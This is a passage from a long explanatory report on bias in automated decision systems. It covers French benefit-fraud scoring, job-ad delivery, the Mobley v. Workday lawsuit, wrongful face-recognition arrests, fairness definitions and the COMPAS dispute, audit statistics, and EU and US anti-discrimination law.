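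Reweighting can balance errors in past cases, but new applicants may differ from the people officials investigated before. Amsterdam's pilot shows that the correction did not carry over, much as the X-ray models became less fair at new hospitals. The pilot doesn't show why this happened, or that every such model would fail. Still, Amsterdam found the problem because it tested the system on real applications before adopting it permanently, and it was willing to stop.

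### France's benefit scores in 2026

France still uses a model on a far larger scale. CNAF, the national family benefits fund, scores more than 13 million households every month. The score estimates the risk that a household has received over €600 too much in six months. Staff see the files in order of score and decide which to check.

In January 2026, CNAF, France's national family benefits fund, began using a new version of the algorithm that supports its checks on claimants, and published its source code for the first time. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the fund left out nationality, gender and address but kept income and benefit payments. The algorithm uses a formula with 17 variables for months before France began to pre-fill claimants' income declarations, and one with 11 for later months.

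Both are logistic regressions, so each characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment. These are some of the multipliers for later months, from La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing by a digital rights group and its allies:

| Characteristic | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Average benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.8 |
| Over €250 a month in wage top-ups for low earners | 2.6 |
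| Two or more changes in entitlement to minimum income support | 1.8 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.4 |

If a household with none of these characteristics has a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9, a household with the first three has odds about 8.4 times as high (1.8 × 2.6 × 1.8), which is a risk of 48%. The score depends heavily on signs of poverty, though no variable in the formula has that name.

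The effect on single parents is the best documented. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics working group, reports that 31% of single-parent households had a long-running overpayment, compared with 18% of all households. Single parents accounted for 27% of long and large overpayments, but 49% of the top 1% of scores under the previous model. Selecting only the highest scores can exaggerate a difference between groups, because a group with somewhat higher scores is heavily over-represented at the top.

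CNAF expects single parents' share of checks to fall if staff work further down the list. The first three rows below follow from its estimates. The last two also assume that single parents head about 16% of households. The overpayment figures imply this share if they all use the same definition.

| | Top 1% checked | Top 5% checked |
|---|---|---|
| Households checked | 138,000 | 690,000 |
| Single parents' share of checks | about 50% | 40–43% |
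| Single-parent households checked | about 69,000 | 276,000–297,000 |
| Chance of a check for a single parent | 3.2% | 13–14% |
| Chance for any other household | 0.6% | 3.4–3.6% |

Checking more households would make the list look more balanced, but at least four times as many single parents would face a check. Overpayments are about twice as common among single parents as among other households, but in both columns the gap in the chance of a check is wider than that.

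There is less evidence on disability. According to La Quadrature du Net, an internal CNAF study found that families receiving an allowance for a disabled child were over-represented in the top 5% of scores. So were households with a claimant or partner from outside the European Union, even though the model did not use nationality. The working group recommended that CNAF extend its detailed analysis of single parents to nationality and disability.

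CNAF replies that means-tested benefits inevitably reflect people's finances, and that the only alternative to using such data is random selection. It stresses that staff make the final decision. According to the minutes, under the old model staff left 37% of the highest-scoring files unchecked for a year, but they checked nearly all of the top 1%.

The fund also says that the algorithm prompts under 1% of its checks, but that total includes millions of automatic data comparisons. The algorithm prompts 6.5% of the checks carried out by staff. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* found that the algorithm had flagged seven in ten of the people who faced the most invasive investigations. These figures are compatible, but the last is the most relevant to the risk of a home search.

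Fifteen organisations challenged CNAF's scoring algorithm in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more joined later. France's rights ombudsman supported the claim of discrimination, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). In January 2026, the group expected a public hearing that spring. CNAF's published figures show whom the model ranks highly but don't include false positive rates by group, so they don't show whether it wrongly flags single parents more often.

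### Who sees a job advertisement

Advertising platforms also choose between people, but those not chosen rarely find out. An employer can ask a platform to show a job advertisement to all adults in a region, and the platform then decides which of them see it.

Each time a user opens a page, advertisers compete in an automatic auction. In simplified form, the platform ranks each advertisement by

value = advertiser's bid × predicted chance that this user will respond

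Suppose an employer bids $10 per click for a forestry job advertisement, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click. The advertisement is worth 30 cents when the user is a man and 10 cents when the user is a woman. If the best competing advertisement is worth 20 cents for either user, a threefold difference in predicted interest means that only men see the job. Even if predicted interest is equal, women can be excluded because other advertisers bid more to reach them.

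Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for 11 types of job and gave them all the same target audience and budget (*Discrimination through Optimization*, 2019). In the most extreme cases, the advertisements reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

Facebook did not report users' race, so the researchers drew their audience from North Carolina voter records, which list race. They targeted only Black voters in some areas and only white voters in others, so they could infer a viewer's likely race from the location of each view. They then swapped the areas to cancel out regional differences.

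Researchers tested whether users' reactions explained why an advertising platform showed some advertisements mostly to men. They used pictures so transparent that people could not see them but software could. Advertisements with invisible pictures meant to appeal to men still went mostly to men. Since users could not react to the pictures, the platform's automatic analysis of them must have influenced delivery.

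The team measured who saw the advertisements but not who applied or was hired, and had to infer from the results how the auction worked. Facebook responded that it had changed its targeting tools and was examining its delivery system. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, agreed to build a system to reduce such gaps in housing advertisements, so the 2019 figures may not describe delivery today.

### Being scored more often

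Some critics argue that scoring harms poorer people before any question of accuracy arises, because they are scored so much more often. Equal error rates do not answer this objection. The average number of false flags a household receives is

number of times scored × false positive rate

With a false positive rate of 1%, a household scored every month for five years would get 0.6 false flags on average, compared with 0.01 for a household scored once, for a mortgage. A household's scores tend to be similar from month to month, so some households would be falsely flagged repeatedly and others never, but the average would be the same.

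Poorer people also supply more data. Rotterdam could use caseworkers' remarks about people's appearance and attitude only because those people had to attend appointments to keep their benefits, so there are no such remarks about someone who lives on savings.

The harm from more frequent scoring depends on what follows a score, and it is a burden mainly when the score is used to find wrongdoing. CNAF calculates roughly 1,000 scores for every check that its algorithm prompts, and from March 2026 it planned to leave at least 24 months between checks on the same household, instead of 12 or 18. Most scores therefore have no visible effect, although people may still object to the monitoring itself. In the American hospital, a high score brought help, so Black patients lost out because the algorithm selected too few of them.

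Governments need to check how they spend public money, and CNAF says its checks also uncover benefits people were owed but never received. However, it trained the model to find overpayments, so any underpayments the checks uncover are a by-product. People who don't claim benefits may also be poor judges of whether claimants accept this trade-off. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which non-claimants consistently overestimated how much claimants trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when they were paid to guess accurately.

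In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, French legislators have proposed choosing claimants for checks at random where nothing suggests fraud, regardless of income, family situation or benefits. This would give single parents the same chance of a check as other claimants. It would probably find fewer overpayments per check, since, judging by CNAF's figures, only about 18 in 100 random checks would find a long-running one. It would also leave the larger inequality in place, because people who never claim benefits would still not be checked.

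## Court cases and first-hand accounts

Court files and interviews can show what happened to someone a model got wrong. Records of deployed systems seldom do, although they show whom the model ranked highly. A well-documented case can establish the chain of events from what went into the software to what people did with the result, and it can reveal a mechanism that researchers had not thought to test. But it cannot show how often a system makes such errors, because the people whom the same system treated correctly have no reason to sue and are not counted.

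In American lawsuits, judges also make many rulings before anyone has proved anything. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a plausible claim. If the judge lets the claim proceed, the allegations are still unproven.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his allegations. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, which suggested his race, sex and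 age. He also alleges that personality tests in some applications could reveal depression or anxiety.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off, according to the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Mobley alleges that some of the tools learn from a company's existing staff and so favour applicants who resemble them.

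A rejection within an hour in the middle of the night suggests that software made the decision, but the software could be applying a simple rule, such as requiring a certificate. A long run of rejections is also weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. Suppose every application has a 3% chance of leading to an interview, regardless of who sends it. The chance that 100 applications all fail is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Among 10,000 people who each apply for 100 jobs, about 480 would get no interviews, and any of them might reasonably suspect discrimination. Finding out whether the tools treat groups differently requires comparing the results of many applicants.

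The case has moved slowly towards that comparison:

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley rewrite it |
| July 2024 | Lin allowed disparate impact claims over race, age and disability, and dismissed claims of intentional discrimination |
| May 2025 | Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim |
| March 2026 | Lin held that federal age law covers job applicants, and dismissed some state claims and one disability claim, with permission to amend them |
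| May 2026 | Another judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests |
| June 2026 | Lin allowed the amended state and disability claims |
| July 2026 | Lin refused Workday an early appeal on the age claim |

Workday argued that it only supplied software, but in July 2024 Lin held that it could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had delegated the screening of applicants to its tools. The ruling matters for other software companies. By April 2026, the case had thousands of plaintiffs, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

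In the disability claim addressed by the June 2026 ruling, one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges discrimination over asthma and a history of cancer. The complaint alleges that hiring tools can treat gaps in employment, medical leave or signs of treatment and recovery as "proxy indicators" of poor health. Lin let the claim stand, but lawyers at Duane Morris point out in a podcast that Workday had argued only that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add the allegations, not that the allegations were insufficient. The ruling therefore does not show that Workday's tools penalise gaps or decide whether doing so would be illegal.

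Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that claims under California law survived because Workday allegedly runs the screening from its headquarters there, even when applicants live elsewhere. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked to add it, not because of any finding about how the tools treat Asian American applicants. The plaintiffs still allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40.

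Workday says that the claims are false, that its tools do not make hiring decisions, and that they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The last point does not answer the proxy claim, because software could count a proxy such as steady employment as a job qualification.

The data that could settle the dispute are hard to obtain. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain that lawyer-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests because its lawyers chose the data and used the results for legal advice. The judge also found that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data, though some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge did order Workday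 to produce its own employment records, since it uses the same tools to hire its staff.

The two sides were still gathering evidence when Lin refused the early appeal in July. In late August, CDF Labor Law (2026) described the May decision as the latest guidance from the case. No court has yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

### From a face match to a jail cell

The case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, shows what police can do with a false face recognition match. Benchmarks measure how often such matches occur, but not how police use them. Yu and Wessler describe her case in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her.

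1. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture from a security camera to a mailing list of police and private investigators.
2. Someone on the list ran the picture through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph. Such searches usually return a list of similar faces, so a person may have picked her from several candidates. The police did not learn who had run the search or how.
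3. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified Williams. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized".
4. Detectives compared the two pictures and thought they looked alike. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, or follow up another name that appeared on a fraudulent cheque.
5. Police obtained arrest warrants without telling the court about the face recognition search.
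6. In June 2021, guards at a military base in Oklahoma checked Williams's identity and found the warrants. She spent six months in jail before the authorities dropped the last charges, and she lost her job.

In other cases, police added a photo line-up before the arrest. A line-up is a useful check if police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to appearance, but after a face search it mostly repeats the same evidence. The software has picked the suspect from a large database for looking like the culprit, and the other people in the line-up usually look less similar. A witness who chooses the best likeness will therefore tend to choose the same person. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests after line-ups of this kind. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after someone who had seen the theft only on security video picked him out of a line-up.

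Under most police policies, a face recognition match is already treated as only a lead. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky went further and held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud, continue his suit against the detective, but does not decide it.

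### Why the arrests do not give an error rate

The ACLU's April 2026 list names 14 people whom American police wrongfully arrested after a false match. Osorio is not on it, so the known total is at least 15. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine by March 2026. According to both sources, most of those arrested were Black. Some, including Kimberlee Williams, are white.

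Neither total is close to complete. A Washington Post investigation, described in the AI Incident Database, found that police often did not tell defendants about the software. The lists may also leave out people who were convicted because they could not prove they were somewhere else.

Calculating an error rate also requires the number of searches, which Detroit publishes but most police forces do not. Detroit police ran 100 searches in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. One led to the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. That is a rate of 1%, with a margin of error from about 0.03% to 5.4% because it is based on a single case. The rate counts only known wrongful arrests, so it excludes any other false matches that police discarded.

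The racial mix of the list cannot show that the software is biased, either. Suppose 70% of searches are for Black suspects, and every search is equally likely to end in a wrongful arrest. On average, 70% of the people wrongfully arrested would be Black, even if the software was no more likely to make an error when searching for a Black suspect. The evidence that false matches are more common for some groups comes from benchmarks. The arrests show that a false match can put someone in jail, and that the checks meant to prevent this have repeatedly failed.

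### A video interview

In March 2025, the ACLU of Colorado and other groups filed a complaint with the state's civil rights agency on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit. According to the complaint, she applied for a promotion and had to take a video interview on a platform made by HireVue. She asked for captions written by a person, and Intuit refused. Intuit then turned her down, and her feedback included advice to practise "active listening".

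The complaint alleges that automated speech recognition works worse for Deaf speakers and for people who speak English with an Indigenous accent or dialect. Intuit and HireVue both said the complaint had no merit. Intuit said it offers reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment in this interview.

The complaint asks an agency to investigate, so it contains allegations rather than findings. If HireVue is right, no model scored D.K.'s speech, and the case is about missing captions and human judgement. Even if the complaint is right, one interview cannot show how much of the problem came from her deafness and how much from her accent.

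### Body scanners and transgender travellers

The scanners at American airports long required an officer to press a pink or blue button for each traveller. The software compared the scan with a standard female or male body and marked any difference for a search. In *Design Justice* (2020), Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, describes from experience how either button produced a false alarm. The scanner flagged the groin if the officer chose female and the chest if the officer chose male.

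In the 2015 U.S. Transgender Survey, an online survey of 27,715 transgender adults, 43% of those who had gone through airport security in the previous year reported at least one problem related to their gender. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. The figure also includes problems with officers as well as scanners, so it is not a false alarm rate. In 2022, the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, announced new scanner software that would not need officers to press a male or female button.

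A benchmark could easily have missed this problem. If the testers had recruited only people whose bodies matched one of the two settings, the scanner would have performed well.

### Disabled people and chatbots

Interviews can also identify harms that an automated test would not check for. Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."*, held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot and discussed its answers. Participants seldom found the answers openly offensive, but more often objected to familiar stereotypes, such as the idea that disabled people exist to inspire others or need a non-disabled person to rescue them.

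Chatbots can also help disabled people. In a 2023 study led by Kate Glazko, researchers with and without disabilities recorded their own use of generative AI for three months. They found many uses for it but had trouble checking its output. A blind person who asks for a description of a picture may have no way to notice a mistake. A benchmark would count that mistake the same as one a sighted user would spot at once.

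These studies are too small to show how common the problems are, and the participants were not a random sample of disabled people. The chatbots they used are also several years old. The studies are useful for identifying what a larger test should measure.

### Why group averages work badly for disability

A group's average can hide differences within the group, as it did for darker-skinned women in early tests of gender classifiers. The problem is worse for disability, because a system can exclude people with one impairment while working normally for people with another.

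Suppose a company gives a video assessment to 100 disabled applicants, five of whom are Deaf. The assessment passes half of non-disabled applicants and half of the other 95 disabled applicants, but none of the Deaf applicants. The pass rate is then 47.5% for disabled applicants and 50% for everyone else. Chance could easily produce a gap of 2.5 points in a group of 100, so an audit would find no problem even though the assessment excluded every Deaf applicant.

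Splitting disabled people into smaller groups helps only if the groups are large enough. The company would need about 50 Deaf applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 50% to 30%. If one applicant in 200 is Deaf, it would need about 10,000 applicants in total, all willing to disclose whether they are Deaf, and many would not be. Even then, the Deaf group would include people who sign, lip-read or speak, and the same assessment could affect them differently.

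The result also depends on what help a person receives. A Deaf applicant might fail an interview without captions but pass the same interview with them. In a dataset that records only "disabled: yes", the difference between the two results would look like random variation.

A single case is more informative about disability bias than about race or gender bias. One rejected application is weak evidence that a model marks down Black applicants, because the rejection could have many other causes. But if a blind applicant cannot operate a test with a screen reader, that one attempt shows the barrier exists, and the company can fix it without first estimating how many people it affects.

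## How audits are done: fairness criteria, statistics and legal duties

Showing that a system treats whole groups differently usually takes an audit, a systematic comparison of its results across many people, though a single blind applicant can reveal that a test does not work with a screen reader. The auditor first has to choose a numerical definition of equal treatment, and the common definitions usually can't all be met at once.

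### Four definitions of fairness

In these formulas, A is a person's group, Y is the true outcome (1 or 0), Ŷ is the model's decision and S is its score. P(X | Z) means the probability of X among people for whom Z is true.

- Demographic parity: the model selects the same share of every group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)
- Equalised odds: sensitivity and the false positive rate are each the same in every group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0
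- Calibration: a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of the outcome, whatever the group. P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s
- Individual fairness: similar people get similar predictions. D(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂)

In the last formula, d is the distance between two people's features, D is the distance between the model's predictions for them, and the constant L limits how sharply predictions can change. This definition needs no data on race or gender, but someone has to decide who counts as similar, such as whether a person with six years' experience and a year's sick leave is similar to one with seven unbroken years. In their survey of fairness methods, Wang and colleagues warn that enforcing individual fairness alone could widen gaps between groups.

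### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows how two of these ideas can clash. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They checked who was charged again within two years, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

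| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as likely to reoffend. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a flag meant much the same for both groups, since about 60% of those flagged in each went on to reoffend.

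Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why a tool can rarely satisfy both. Let p be the share of a group with the outcome (the base rate), TPR the sensitivity, or true positive rate, and PPV the precision, or positive predictive value. Among N people, the model correctly flags TPR × p × N. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

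FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

A model with the same precision and sensitivity in two groups can have different false positive rates solely because the outcome is more common in one group. For example, a model might have precision and sensitivity of 0.8 in two groups of 100 people. If 50 people in the first group have the outcome, the model correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 10 of the other 50, a false positive rate of 0.20. If 20 people in the second group have it, the model correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80, a rate of 0.05.

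Base rates also explain much of the COMPAS gap. If the tool had the same precision and sensitivity for Black defendants as for white ones, the formula would still give a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the model makes no false positives, because the middle term is then zero. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that only equal base rates or perfect prediction remove a similar conflict for calibrated scores. Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so if equalised odds holds and the model is better than guessing, a group with a higher base rate has a higher selection rate.

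Defenders of calibration argue that equalising false positive rates would require a different threshold for each race, so two people with the same risk could get different decisions. Defenders of equal error rates answer that a defendant who will not reoffend gains nothing from a calibrated score. The choice depends partly on what happens to people flagged as high risk, because a false positive matters more if it leads to jail than if it leads to an offer of help.

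Label bias in the arrest records undermines both criteria. If police arrest Black people more readily than others for the same conduct, their recorded base rate and the tool's apparent precision for them are both too high.

### From the decision to the measure

An employer that audits a screening tool first has to define which decision it is auditing, because the gap between groups can differ from one step of hiring to the next. For example, the tool may score every applicant, a recruiter may read only the top 50 applications, and a manager may choose whom to hire.

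Auditors also need to analyze different jobs separately. Suppose a company advances half the applicants for warehouse jobs and a tenth of those for office jobs, regardless of gender. If 80% of the men apply to the warehouse and 80% of the women to the office, 42% of the men and 18% of the women advance overall, although neither job has a gender gap.

Next, the auditor chooses which groups to compare. Checking race and sex separately can miss discrimination against Black women. In a 1976 case, five Black women sued General Motors for laying off its most recently hired workers first. The company had employed white women for years, and the court refused to treat Black women as a group of their own. But combining two sexes, six racial groups and a yes-or-no disability field makes 24 groups, some probably tiny.

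The auditor then needs to know who belongs to each group. Asking people is usually best, but many leave the question blank. Inferring race from surnames and addresses can widen or shrink the measured gap between groups. Some methods avoid group data by improving results for whichever cluster of people the model serves worst. Wang and colleagues point out that such a cluster may consist mainly of misclassified cases rather than members of a disadvantaged community.

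The available data limit the choice of measure. An auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing who would have done the job well, so hiring audits often start there. Error rates require data on how people performed in the job, which an employer rarely has for those it rejected. Calibration is a suitable measure when staff read scores as probabilities. To test whether a language model responds to a name, an auditor can submit applications that differ only in the name, using the employer's format because the format can change the result.

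### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, American federal agencies set out the best-known test of selection rates in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If a racial, ethnic or gender group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact.

| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Ratio to highest |
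|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 120 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 50 | 28 | 56% | 0.93 |
| Black | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0.67 |

The tool fails for Black applicants, but the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 1 point to 39, so the data are consistent with both a trivial difference and a very large one. The gap is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of two groups with white applicants.

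The ratio alone can mislead. If a tool advances 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.8. With 10,000 people in each group, rates of 50% and 45% easily pass the rule, although chance would almost never produce that gap. The ratio also doesn't reflect rejection rates. Selection rates of 98% and 90% give a ratio of 0.92, but one group is rejected five times as often as the other. The *Uniform Guidelines* partly address these problems by letting agencies act on smaller differences that are significant and discount larger ones based on few people.

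### Gaps that arise by chance

Auditors often report the gap between the best- and worst-scoring groups. Even when the groups' true rates are equal, chance alone makes this gap positive, because random error raises some measured rates and lowers others. The gap from chance tends to grow as more groups are compared.

Suppose a tool has the same 50% selection rate for everyone. These are the gaps to expect on average:

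| Number of groups | 100 people in each | 1,000 people in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 4.9 |

With ten groups of 100, the highest rate would typically be about 58% and the lowest about 42%. The ratio between them would be 0.73, so an even-handed tool would typically fail the four-fifths rule. The auditor can check for this by shuffling the group labels thousands of times and recording the gap between the highest and lowest rates each time. A real gap no larger than most of the shuffled ones is weak evidence of bias.

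Small groups create the opposite risk, that an audit will miss a real gap. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size. When a small group is compared with a very large one, an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly

n = 7.85 × r × (1 − r) ÷ (gap)²

Here n is the number of people needed from the small group and r is the selection rate. With r near 50%, and a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the numbers are:

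| True gap | Members needed | Applicants needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 49 | 4,900 |
| 10 points | 196 | 19,600 |
| 5 points | 785 | 78,500 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people. Few employers could test for a 10-point gap against people with a rare disability, or against disabled Black women, with one year of data. Pooling several years of data helps if the tool hasn't changed. Otherwise, an honest auditor reports the confidence interval and states that the audit could not test the group, which is different from finding no gap.

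### What an auditor is allowed to see

| Access | What it allows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sending matched inputs and comparing the answers | How real applicants fared |
| Data on real people and decisions | Selection rates and, if outcomes exist, error rates | Which features caused a gap |
| The model's internals | Probes, removal tests and exact recalculation | Whether the people it rejected were suitable |

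Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a system's outputs, because testers can miss failures they do not think to test for. This is a good reason to want internal access, but auditors also need data on outcomes. Journalists who had obtained Rotterdam's welfare model still could not calculate its error rates by group without the fraud labels.

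The record of who applied and who advanced is usually the most valuable data for auditing a hiring tool, but it is hard for outsiders to get, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* found.

### European law

European Union law already bans indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact, unless the neutral rule that causes it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. But such laws protect listed characteristics. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an AI system could sort people into new classes that match none of these characteristics, and that this sorting could escape most discrimination law even if it reinforced social inequality.

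Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include sex, disability or class.

The ban is narrow even for race. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, it covers software that claims to deduce race from a voice, but not software that sorts people by skin colour. It also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, which developers may need to check that each group is fairly represented. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* raises the question of how the ban would apply to a system that avoids naming a sensitive trait but produces much the same result. For example, a system could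 use skin colour as a proxy for race.

Auditors gained wider permission to use sensitive data in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced an exception for providers of high-risk systems with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI. They may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if:

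- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- they limit reuse of the data, secure them and control who has access
- no other party receives or sees them
- they delete them once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- they record why they needed them

The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to share the data with an independent auditor or a trusted third party, and early deletion could prevent a repeat audit. The version of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* with definitions lists the data covered, including racial or ethnic origin and health but not sex or income. Ordinary data protection law still applies to data on sex and income. Article 4a permits the newly covered organisations to use the listed data to look for bias but does not require them to do so.

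The European Union also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and for deciding on public benefits. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

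### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use some automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the previous year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together, then divides each rate by the highest one. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

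The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. It does not require tests for disability or age. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable ratios but leaves some of the smallest groups unexamined.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no report or notice is ignoring the law or has no such tool.

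The state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement provides more direct evidence. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main American law on job discrimination, a disparate-impact case has up to three stages. The worker shows that a particular practice affects groups unequally. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

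Congress wrote this test into the statute in 1991 and has not repealed it, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, has moved away from enforcing it. An April 2025 executive order directs the agency to take all "appropriate action" to eliminate disparate-impact claims from its enforcement, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In a letter to the agency, Scott, a Democratic congressman, cites a September 2025 report that the EEOC would close workers' disparate-impact complaints. The agency's enforcement plan now puts disparate treatment first, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

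The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official backing too. Constangy's *The Big Ten* describes two planned rules, one to rescind the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines* and one to end the related record-keeping. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected final action on the first in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and that the rescission would not bind other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan went to the White House for review in October. No final rule had been reported by early December.

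The US government is also cutting back the collection of data on workers' race, sex and disability. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end six kinds of workforce report. On 8 December it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category, a requirement dating from 1966, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). These reports cover staff, not applicants, so they could not be used to calculate a hiring tool's selection rates, but they helped the agency decide where to investigate. By 21 September, federal contractors also had to stop using the standard form on which workers disclosed a disability, according to DLA Piper's *US federal*.

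Workers can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves, as the *Mobley* plaintiffs are doing. Disabled workers can also use the Americans with Disabilities Act to challenge a test that screens out even one disabled person, unless the test is job-related and necessary, so they do not need a selection rate for a group too small to measure.

### Should unequal effects be enough?

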